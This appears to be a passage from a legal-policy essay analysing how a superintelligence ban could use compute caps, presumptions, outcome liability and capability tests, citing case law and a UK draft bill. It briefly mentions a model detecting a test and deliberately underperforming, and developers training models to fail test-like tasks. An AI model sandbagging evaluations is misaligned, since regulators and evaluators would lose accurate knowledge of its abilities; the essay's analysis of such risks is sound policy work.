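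The burden of persuasion in merger cases stays with the government. The presumption only requires the companies to produce evidence, and if they do, the government has to prove its case on the whole record. A merger that falls below the thresholds can still be unlawful. The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), an announcement for a debate, describes how several states relied on the presumption against a merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, although they put the combined share in key markets at roughly 27% or more. If courts accept that argument, 30% will not be a firm threshold for the presumption.

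Supporters of the merger presumption value its predictability and the time it saves regulators. Critics think it relies on outdated economics and puts a heavy burden on companies based on weak evidence. Both arguments apply to compute, but the risk of an outdated rule is greater there because a compute threshold has to keep falling as algorithms improve. By contrast, the agencies raised the HHI threshold from 1,800 to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023.

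### Presumptions of reasonable care

Some AI laws and bills contain a presumption in the developer's favor, but they base it on precautions instead of compute. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required developers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a developer carried out the Act's specific duties, such as documenting known risks, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general could rebut the presumption. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

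California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state authorize private organizations to certify AI systems. In one version, if someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill did not become law that year.

The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a model meets the corresponding obligations if it conforms to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. No developer of a general-purpose model can use this presumption yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for these models, and following its Code of Practice doesn't create the presumption.

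In each of these cases, the conduct that earns the presumption is evidence of what the court presumes. A company that documents risks and passes an audit has probably been more careful than one that does neither. Staying under a compute cap is poor evidence of care, because a developer can do so without taking any other precaution.

Compute is more relevant to whether a developer could have foreseen the harm, which often matters in negligence lawsuits. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat compute as an indicator of foreseeability even if no statute mentions it. In the running case, this would help the developer only for the time before the test results arrived.

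### Why criminal trials are different

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Constitution therefore limits presumptions against the accused much more than it limits presumptions in a lawsuit or a licensing hearing.

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied that he had done so purposely or knowingly, as the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Jurors could have thought they had to find intent once they found a voluntary act, or that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked it. Either reading would have relieved the state of part of its burden of proof.

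*Francis v. Franklin* (1985) dealt with an expressly rebuttable presumption. Raymond Franklin, an escaped prisoner, was holding a gun when a homeowner slammed the door, and the gun fired through the door and killed him. Franklin said he had not meant to shoot. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the natural consequences of their acts, but that the presumption may be rebutted. The Court held by 5 votes to 4 that the instruction was still unconstitutional, because a reasonable juror could have understood it to mean that Franklin had to disprove intent.

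Suppose a superintelligence ban made it a crime to recklessly train a system with a precursor capability, and required jurors to presume both the capability and the recklessness if training exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A developer convicted under that presumption would have strong grounds for appeal. The judge could instead tell jurors that they *may* infer recklessness from a very large run, but do not have to. The Court allows such permissive inferences if the conclusion follows reasonably from the facts of the case. An inference from compute alone might fail that test, given efficient algorithms and the many large models that are harmless.

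Congress could punish large runs more simply by making it a crime in itself to exceed the cap. The prosecutor would then have to prove the FLOP total and the required state of mind, but would need no presumption about capability.

A presumption in favor of a developer under the cap raises no such constitutional problem, but it adds little. The developer is already presumed innocent, and the prosecutor bears both burdens. If the evidence is too weak for any reasonable jury to convict, the judge must acquit with or without a compute figure. The ordinary rules also let the developer use its low total to create doubt about recklessness. Telling jurors about the presumption might make them take the total more seriously, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when deciding whether to risk a 20-year sentence for its staff.

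A legislature that wants to protect compliant developers from prison should therefore change the definition of the crime. It could provide that someone who stayed under the cap is guilty only if they kept using a system after learning that it had a precursor capability.

### What evidence could rebut, and who has it

Records of real use may be better evidence against a presumption of compliance than a capability evaluation, though an evaluation is the more obvious choice. If the developer's logs show that the model designed, ran and interpreted most of the laboratory's experiments over three months, a court has little need for an artificial test. Staff messages, compute budgets and the pace of new results could support the same conclusion, or weaken it if, for instance, they show that researchers had to redo most of the model's work.

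Nearly all of this is in the developer's hands. In an American lawsuit the government can demand documents through discovery, but it usually needs some reason to sue first. A presumption that only the developer's own records can rebut would be close to a safe harbor in practice. To prevent that, the statute could require developers to keep logs, give an agency the right to test models under the cap, and withdraw the presumption from any company that refuses access or destroys records. (Without such rules, a developer could also protect itself by never testing its model.)

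The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers of this kind, but access to evidence does not determine how to interpret it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

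Her point matters for rebuttal. Suppose the developer gave its model 50 research tasks and stopped testing because the model had completed only 10. A regulator who sees only that result might conclude that the model is far from automating the laboratory. The result is much less reassuring if the regulator also knows that each task had a 20-minute limit and that the model was still making progress on 25 of them.

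Forecasts are weaker evidence than finished tests. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores from developers who contest the presumption, which makes sense when a model doesn't exist yet. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers respond that such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong, and that the underlying ability grows smoothly. Even if they are right, a court may care about the all-or-nothing measure. A model that gets 90% of the way through every experiment and then fails hasn't automated research, but a small improvement could quickly change that.

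Completed tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may score well because its training data contained the answers, or because the tasks were much tidier than real research. It may score badly because the evaluators gave it poor tools, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability. Good evaluators can reduce these errors by writing new tasks from recent unpublished work and by comparing the model with human researchers under the same conditions. They can't yet give a court a measured error rate for judging whether a model is "close to superintelligence", because there is no large set of models whose true status everybody agrees on.

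### How much one positive test proves

An invented example shows why error rates matter. Suppose that 1% of the models trained under the cap are dangerously close to superintelligence, and that a test flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless models (its false positive rate).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models under the cap are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 585 flagged models, 90 are dangerous, so a model with one positive result has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. Although the test is fairly accurate, most of the alarms are false because harmless models are so much more common.

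Now suppose the evaluators give all the flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. A model flagged twice therefore has a 77% chance of being dangerous (81 out of about 106).

The general formula uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

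The odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 99, and each positive result multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, which is 18. A negative result multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. The table also shows the results if 5% of the models are dangerous.

| Results of independent tests | Chance of danger if 1% of models are dangerous | Chance of danger if 5% are |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 15% | 49% |
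| One positive and one negative | 2% | 9% |
| Two positive | 77% | 94% |
| Three positive | 98% | Over 99% |

The ordinary civil standard requires a probability above 50%. If the starting chance is 1%, one positive result doesn't meet that standard, but two do, raising the probability to 77%. Courts don't define "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a number. People who try usually suggest 90% or more, so 77% would be too low for a conviction. "Clear and convincing evidence" has no official number either, but if a court took it to mean about 75%, two positive results would barely be enough.

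After one test flags the developer's model, the chance that it is dangerous is 15%. A judge who ignored the starting chance might put it at 95%, because the test wrongly flags only 5% of harmless models. A presumption in favor of models under the cap, even in Thayer's weak form, is useful here if it reminds the court that most such models are harmless.

But a starting chance of 1% may be wrong for the model in question. The starting chance will rise as better methods let developers do more with the same compute. It is also higher for a model that evaluators tested because an employee reported strange results than for one they picked at random. If the starting chance is about 5.3%, a single positive test raises it to 50%. In the running case, the developer used four-fifths of the cap and its staff may have noticed that the model was doing most of their work, so 1% seems too low.

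The 77% figure also depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless model that the first test flagged than any other harmless model. Tests often aren't independent. For example, two evaluators may use similar programming tasks, and a harmless model that has memorized the solutions will do well on both. If the second test repeats every one of the first test's mistakes, the chance of danger stays at 15%.

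Partial overlap between the tests also makes the second one much less useful. Suppose the second test still flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models, but wrongly flags half of the 495 harmless ones because it shares some of the first test's flaws. The chance that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous is then 81 out of about 329, or 25%. The second test would have to clear roughly five-sixths of the false alarms to raise that chance to 50%.

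The same problem affects negative results that a developer offers in its defense. In the table, one independent negative result reduces the chance of danger from 15% to 2%. That reduction would be unjustified if the developer commissioned ten tests and showed the court only the one its model failed. A statute could require both sides to disclose every test they ran, and let the court appoint an evaluator who writes new tasks and uses different software and graders.

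## Liability for the outcome whatever the compute used

Under residual outcome liability, a developer is liable for building the forbidden system, or for coming close to building it, even if it obeyed every compute limit. Staying under the cap therefore gives the developer no legal benefit against such a claim, as it would under a safe harbor or a presumption. The cap still makes training runs above it illegal, and outcome liability is a separate rule that covers systems built below it.

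### Forms the liability can take

The separate rule can create a crime, impose a duty to pay damages or grant a power to stop the system, and a legislature can combine these.

A developer would normally be guilty of a crime only if it knew the facts that made its conduct illegal, such as test results showing that its model can automate AI research, or was reckless about them. Strict civil liability requires neither knowledge nor recklessness. A law can also let officials halt or destroy a system solely because of how dangerous it is, even if the developer did nothing wrong.

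ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom, would create both a crime and a power to halt. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill but may take narrower measures on national security.

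The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralize, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It is a crime to work on developing such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Individuals face up to life in prison, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

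The draft has no compute cap. It uses compute for monitoring, and requires designated suppliers to keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one gets and, as far as the suppliers know, what it is for. A small FLOP total would therefore not be a defense in itself, but it could help a developer accused of recklessness, because the court has to consider how foreseeable the risk was.

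After a conviction, the court must order the destruction of the model's files and any relevant code and hardware, unless investigators need them. The Home Secretary can act much sooner by giving an emergency direction, even if the company has broken no rule. A direction can make the company stop an activity or restrict its use of a system for up to six months at a time. The Home Secretary must state the evidence, consider whether milder measures would work, and explain each renewal to Parliament.

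### How courts treat compliance when someone sues

American courts already use a form of residual liability in injury lawsuits. A company that followed every safety regulation can present its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care, but a jury may still find that it should have done more. In an early example, *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the Supreme Court let the jury consider whether a railroad should have posted a flagman at a crossing where someone had died, although no statute required one.

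In negligence cases, violating a regulation counts for more than complying with it. Justia's notes on California's standard jury instructions, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, quote the rule that a violation of the law raises a presumption of negligence, but compliance does not prove its absence. Lawfare expects courts to apply similar reasoning to frontier AI developers. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive. Noncompliance was also rarely sufficient by itself, perhaps because many technical standards are voluntary.

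The usual explanation is that most regulations set a minimum. Officials write them for typical cases, and the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how lawsuits let people argue that an unusual case needs a higher standard. A compute cap falls well short of a full safety standard. If the developer in the running case left the model's files on an unprotected server and a thief used them to attack a hospital, the developer's use of 8×10^24 FLOP would be almost irrelevant to whether it had been careless.

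Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, distinguishes regulations that set a minimum standard of safety from those that fully resolve the safety question. He argues that courts defer to a legislature's policy decision wherever it is relevant to the lawsuit, even if the legislature was not thinking about lawsuits. He cites *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court had to decide whether a psychotherapist must protect someone whom a patient may attack. California's legislature had already weighed patients' privacy against public safety in a rule of evidence that removed confidentiality for dangerous patients, and the court relied on that balance when it created the new duty.

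A developer could use Geistfeld's argument by claiming the legislature weighed the dangers of AI and chose 10^25 FLOP as the acceptable level. That claim would be fairly persuasive if the statute said that smaller systems were safe enough. It would be weak if the legislature chose the number because inspectors can check it, and it would fail if the same statute contained an outcome rule for systems below the cap.

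Regulators can permit something without finding it safe. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal regulation let carmakers choose between two kinds of seatbelt for certain seats. The Supreme Court held that the regulation did not prevent a state lawsuit claiming that Mazda had chosen the less safe one. A cap of 10^25 FLOP likewise lets developers choose among many training runs, some of them much more dangerous than others.

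### Chemical weapons missing from the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a list of chemicals with a broader prohibition. The OPCW, which administers the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless someone has them for a permitted purpose, in quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

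The definition of a toxic chemical is just as broad. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, it covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, wherever and however it was made. The treaty's three schedules list particular chemicals for inspectors to check, but an OPCW guide states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

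Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, since water companies and factories need large amounts of it. But an army that fills bombs with chlorine has chemical weapons. In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The schedules did not list Novichoks until 2020, but the agent used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon because of its purpose.

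Under residual outcome liability, a compute cap serves the same purpose as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It helps inspectors choose which training runs to check, while the superintelligence ban determines what is illegal. A developer that built a superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it used only 8×10^24 FLOP, just as the Salisbury attackers could not have defended themselves by pointing out that the schedules did not list Novichoks.

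The parallel is weaker on intent. A drum of chlorine becomes a weapon because its owner plans to use it as one, whereas the developer in the running case planned to make an ordinary model. A ban that copied the general purpose criterion would clear the developer, at least until it used the model to build a more dangerous one. That would be a poor result if the main fear is that a very capable system could do unintended harm. S. 5493 avoids this problem by banning certain abilities whatever the purpose.

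The treaty's requirement that types and quantities fit the stated purpose would still be useful, because it lets inspectors judge intent from physical facts. Suppose the developer says it keeps the model to help customers fix software, but has given the model 2,000 chips and access to its own training code. An inspector would have good reason to doubt this explanation.

The other detail is an exception for by-products. A factory that unavoidably makes a restricted chemical during lawful work does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3% of its total product and the factory is subject to declaration and inspection. An AI law could similarly spare a developer that found an unexpected precursor capability, reported it and let inspectors in. But it could not include a similar percentage limit, because nobody can measure a model's research ability as a share of the whole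 model.

### Drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones

Drug laws have the same difficulty with lists, since a chemist can change a banned molecule slightly and sell the result. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which covers substances whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in schedule I or II, the most tightly controlled categories. The act also refers to substances with a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, and to those that a seller represents or intends to have such an effect. Federal law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a schedule I drug.

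In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided what a defendant must know. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders known as bath salts, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". The store paid $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. McFadden compared the powders to cocaine and crystal meth, but some of his labels said "not for human consumption" or claimed that the product did not contain certain controlled drugs and analogues.

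The trial judge told the jury to decide whether McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and had intended people to consume it. The jury did not have to find that he knew the substance was controlled, and it convicted him on all nine counts.

The justices agreed that these instructions were inadequate. Prosecutors had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could do this by showing that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was. Or they could show that he knew which analogue he was selling and the features that made it one, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict.

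Chief Justice Roberts did not accept that knowing a drug's identity is always enough. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. Someone can know what a less familiar drug is without knowing that the law restricts it.

Under the majority's approach, the developer in the running case would have the required knowledge once it understood the test results, because it would then know the feature that made the model illegal. It could not avoid liability by never asking a lawyer whether the statute covered the model. On Roberts's view, an engineer who knew that the model was good at research but did not know that the law restricted such models might have a defense.

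Prosecutors would need other evidence of knowledge for the period before the tests. *McFadden* lists concealment and evasive behavior among the circumstantial evidence that can prove knowledge. In an AI case, that might include instructions to delete early test scores or a decision to split one training run among several subsidiaries. A label like "not for autonomous research" would do little to protect a developer that advertised the model to research laboratories.

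A legislature could write an analogue rule for AI by banning any system whose abilities are substantially similar to those of a system regulators have already banned. Suppose regulators ban a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP because it completes 80% of a fixed set of research tasks. A new model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP would very likely be an analogue if it completed 76% of the tasks, would be a hard case at 60%, and would not be an analogue at 30%. Because the rule would need a reference model and no superintelligence exists, it would work better for precursor capabilities than for superintelligence itself.

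### What "approaching" superintelligence can mean

The emergency power in ControlAI's draft applies when a listed skill "has reached, or is approaching," a level that poses a material risk to national security. Nobody can precisely measure how far a system is from that level, so liability needs a basis that can be proved in court. The main candidates are an attempt to build superintelligence, possession of a precursor capability, and creation of a prohibited risk.

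An attempt depends on intent. American law generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, while English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A company that plans to build superintelligence, rents 10,000 chips and starts training may be guilty even if the model turns out to be useless. The developer in the running case had no such plan, so it is not guilty of an attempt. The law of attempts therefore works well against deliberate violators but poorly when the result surprises the developer.

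A statute lists precursor capabilities, and a system is "approaching" superintelligence if it has one of them. The draft requires the government to list the ability to attack computer networks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, and develop high-risk technology such as weapons. An evaluator who finds a listed ability does not need to estimate how far the system is from superintelligence.

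ControlAI's draft puts automated AI research in a separate category from these skills, "precursor accelerants", and makes pursuing it intentionally a crime with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. The research counts only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning it shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A developer could therefore try to avoid liability by having an employee approve every plan the model proposes. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but has no such wording for research.

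The separate category could also limit the emergency power, which applies only to precursor skills. If the running model's only dangerous ability is AI research, the Home Secretary would have to argue that designing better AI counts as "high-risk technology development", or ask Parliament to approve a new listed skill. A suspension notice would be available if the developer was probably breaking the rule on automated research, but it also requires a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

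Whether a developer is guilty of creating a prohibited risk depends on how dangerous its conduct was and how it responded to the danger. Similarly, a drunk driver is guilty even without hitting anyone. Under the draft, a developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk that its work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This is broader than the usual American definition of recklessness, because a developer can be guilty without ever having thought about the risk. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill.

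The government would also have to prescribe precautions, including filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous skills during training. Skipping them would be enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A court would still have to consider whether a developer that followed them ignored warnings or should have taken further precautions. The draft gives violations more weight than compliance, as the rule in negligence cases does.

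| Meaning of "approaching" | What the prosecution must prove | The running developer before the tests | The same developer if it keeps using the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Intent to build superintelligence and a real step toward it | Not guilty | Guilty only if it is now trying to build superintelligence |
| Possession of a precursor capability | The listed ability and, for a serious crime, knowledge of it | It has the ability but probably not the knowledge | Guilty |
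| Creation of a prohibited risk | A substantial risk and an unreasonable response to it | Depends on what warnings it had during training | Probably guilty, unless it takes strong precautions |

A possession rule fits the running case best, because it depends on facts that a test can establish and clearly separates the time before the results from the time after them. The other two rules are still useful. An attempt rule would let prosecutors charge a company that tries to build superintelligence and fails. A risk rule would cover a company that keeps training despite repeated warnings but carefully avoids running the test that would give it knowledge.

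### Damages that arrive too late

All three rules allow the government to act before anyone gets hurt. A lawsuit for damages normally can't begin until someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

Legal scholars disagree about which kind of civil liability suits AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, partly because it is the most flexible kind of tort claim. A post from LawAI argues that the usual test of reasonable care may be inadequate for the most significant AI risks. Under strict liability, a developer's compliance with the cap would be irrelevant, because the developer would be liable for harm it caused however careful it had been. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* compares strict liability for AI to the rule for people who use dynamite, but warns that relying heavily on tort law may be premature while norms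 for AI are still forming.

None of these options solves the problem of a company that can't pay. If a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, and the developer has assets A, then

expected payment = p × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $200 million. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. It would reduce the developer's expected payment by $100 million, so a developer that considered only its own liability would not pay for it. Strict liability doesn't change this calculation, because the developer still can't lose more than $20 billion.

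A legislature could require insurance. With $100 billion of coverage, the expected payment in this example would rise to $1.2 billion, and the insurer would have reason to demand safety measures. But the expected payment would still be far below the expected harm, and no insurer could cover a loss large enough to bankrupt the insurance industry.

Even a defendant with unlimited wealth could not make up for irreversible harm. Damages give victims money in place of what they lost, which requires surviving victims, functioning courts and a defendant whom the courts can still control. If a system had permanently disempowered humanity, there might be none of these. Civil liability can still discourage smaller accidents, but a superintelligence ban needs powers that officials can use as soon as they find a dangerous capability.

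### The vagueness doctrine

A law that acts before harm occurs has to describe the dangerous system in advance. Many critics doubt that it can do so clearly enough to give developers fair notice.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Some uncertainty is acceptable. For example, laws against reckless driving are valid even though drivers have to guess what a jury will consider reckless.

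In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony included crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than look at what the defendant had done. The Court found this too uncertain, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that depend on how risky someone's actual conduct was.

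A ban on systems that can automate AI research is easier to defend in court, since a judge can examine the actual model. A ban on any system that might eventually contribute to superintelligence would be much harder to defend, because judges would have to imagine future inventions and estimate what they would make possible.

The Court also tolerates more uncertainty in business regulation than in ordinary criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld a local ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that companies can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask officials what they mean, and that mistakes are less serious when the penalties are civil. A developer that can rent 4,200 chips can afford a lawyer to advise it on the rules, but the stricter criminal-law test would apply if it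 faced a 20-year prison sentence.

### The objection to "could lead to"

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that S. 5493, by using the phrase "could lead to", would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. He adds that people can argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill's other verb, "automate", has no such qualifier. He concludes that, by the sponsors' own account of current models, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are already developing.

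The objection combines vagueness with breadth, which need different answers. "Could lead to" is vague if courts can use it to add traits to the six in the bill. Skill at mathematics or at writing good code, for instance, could lead to superintelligence. If only the six listed traits count, the phrase merely explains why Congress chose them, and most of the vagueness is in words such as "greatly".

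Clearer definitions would not answer the objection that a ban is too broad. A law that banned all models trained since 2024 would give people clear notice of what is prohibited and would still outlaw a great many useful products. Supporters can reply that some of these models are dangerous enough to ban, but they have to defend that claim on the merits.

Schlangen's complaint about punishing potential harm is weaker. Governments routinely ban the possession of explosives without waiting for an explosion, and acting only after superintelligence had done damage would defeat the point of banning it. The important issue is how strongly the trait must be linked to the danger.

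### Hernandez's case against defining a ban by its outcome

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticizes proposals that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as any AI that could cause human extinction. She argues that if the definition depends on the final outcome, the law can't apply until it is too late to enforce.

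She wants strict liability for dangerous precursor states, with thresholds as precise as those in nuclear agreements. Those agreements use amounts such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. For AI, she suggests thresholds based on abilities such as autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception, though only as illustrations.

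Hernandez accepts that ordinary criminal law uses fuzzy terms. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter makes a tragic mistake, but civilization survives it. She also expects an AGI ban to work like the EU's AI Act, which doesn't stop companies from building prohibited systems internally and mainly punishes violations with fines. Companies could then treat the ban the way multinationals treat tax law, complying technically while avoiding most of what it was meant to achieve. In her view, a ban that companies avoid by 80% would be a failure.

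Her argument is decisive against a ban that depends on extinction having happened. It has less force against ControlAI's draft, which covers systems that *can* cause serious damage, so officials can act earlier. But nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat the British army. In practice, officials would have to infer this from narrower abilities, which is close to what Hernandez recommends.

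Her examples also support strict liability more clearly in civil law than in criminal law. She cites American export controls, under which supplying restricted software without a license is a violation regardless of intent. That is true of civil penalties, but a criminal conviction under those rules generally requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. A superintelligence ban could divide penalties the same way, with immediate orders and fines for any precursor capability and prison only for people who knew about it.

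Hernandez opposes using a compute cap to make up for a poor definition. She warns that policymakers will choose compute because they can measure it, and that company lawyers will then find ways around it. Residual outcome liability partly addresses this, since a developer gains much less by finding ways to stay under the cap. But companies can design around a test score too. If a model becomes illegal when it completes 80% of an official set of research tasks, a developer may stop training at 78%, or train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test.

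### What the replies can fix

Defenders of residual liability can reduce the fair-notice problem in several ways, starting with a knowledge requirement. In *McFadden*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness argument partly because such requirements "alleviate" the concern and limit prosecutors' discretion. A knowledge requirement protects the developer in the running case for the period before its tests, when it did not know what the model could do. It helps less if the law is unclear about what someone has to know. An engineer may know that a model completes 60% of a set of research tasks without knowing whether this "could lead to" superintelligence.

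The UK draft offers individuals less protection. A defendant who relies on its general defense has to show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who never asked what a project was for would probably not qualify.

A closed list of precursors would give fairer notice of what is illegal. The statute could drop "could lead to" and forbid a model that completes a specified share of research tasks without human help, under conditions that an agency publishes in advance. This would remove most of the vagueness but leave the objections about breadth and evasion. It could also make the law precise about the wrong things. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular models and features, and critics complained that some features had little to do with how dangerous a gun was.

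Advance rulings would help with borderline systems. A developer could send its test results to the agency and ask whether it may continue, much as a taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service how a planned transaction will be taxed. This works well for a finished model but not for a training run that hasn't started, because the agency can't predict the model's abilities any better than the developer can. A ruling could instead allow training to continue until a checkpoint reaches a certain score, and then require the developer to stop and ask again. The agency would need to be able to withdraw its permission when new evidence appeared. Otherwise the ruling would act as a safe harbor, protecting the developer even if later tests showed that the system violated the ban.

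Issuing a civil order before bringing criminal charges gives a developer the clearest notice. The order specifies the model, the forbidden activity and the deadline for stopping, so a developer that disobeys can hardly claim that it did not understand the law. Under ControlAI's draft, ignoring an emergency direction can lead to up to two years in prison. The draft also requires a self-reporting system, so that developers that took prescribed precautions are not afraid to report accidental results. The developer in the running case would do best to report the model, switch it off and wait for the order.

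An official who relies on a bad test may order a harmless model shut down, and its customers will lose a service they depend on. A prompt hearing and a short time limit on the order would reduce this damage but not eliminate it. Orders are also a weak deterrent if they are the only sanction, since a company could deliberately build a dangerous system and expect at worst to be told to stop. That is a good reason to keep a criminal offense for people who knowingly build one.

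The fair-notice objection remains strongest against punishing the original training run. If the developer had no warning signs and the statute relied on an open-ended phrase, a prison sentence for training with 8×10^24 FLOP would be unfair and probably unconstitutional in the United States. The case would be very different if early checkpoints had done a third of the laboratory's research and managers had discussed the results and decided to continue.

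## What each arrangement leads developers to do

Managers who see such a warning will weigh what they could earn by continuing against what they expect to lose. An example with invented figures compares these amounts under a safe harbor, a presumption and outcome liability.

### Two projects under the cap

A hypothetical developer can choose between two projects that both stay under the compute cap. The cautious one earns $20 million and can't produce a forbidden system. The ambitious one earns $100 million but has a 30% chance of producing a forbidden system, for which the penalty is $500 million.

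The developer won't always pay that penalty, because the government has to find the system and prove its case. Suppose the chance of liability for a forbidden system, *q*, is zero under a safe harbor, 30% under a presumption of lawfulness and 60% under outcome liability. The ambitious project is then worth

100 − 0.30 × *q* × 500

which comes to 100, 55 and 10. A developer that cares only about money will choose the ambitious project under a safe harbor or a presumption. Under outcome liability it will choose the cautious project, because 20 is more than 10.

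That ranking reverses if the developer can pay only 200. The table shows what the ambitious project is worth in each case.

| Arrangement | Chance of liability | Developer can pay 500 | Developer can pay only 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Presumption of lawfulness | 30% | 55 | 82 |
| Outcome liability | 60% | 10 | 64 |

The developer has only 200 to lose, so it prefers the ambitious project even under outcome liability. Even if the government caught every forbidden system, the ambitious project would still be worth 40, twice as much as the cautious one. At a 60% chance of liability, the developer would need assets of about 444 for the cautious project to become the better choice.

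Other sanctions help somewhat. If a developer found liable also lost all of the project's revenue, the ambitious project would be worth 46 to the poorer developer, which is still more than 20. Prison may work better, because managers can't avoid it by running a company with few assets.

Liability can also affect how carefully a developer carries out the ambitious project. Suppose that spending 10 on safer training methods would halve the chance of a forbidden system, from 30% to 15%. Under outcome liability, this would save the richer developer 45 in expected penalties and the poorer one 18, so both would spend the money. Under a presumption, it would save them 22.5 and 9, so only the richer one would. Under a safe harbor, it would save them nothing, so neither would. Outcome liability therefore makes the poorer developer more careful, even though that developer still goes ahead with the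 project.

### When nobody knows exactly where the line is

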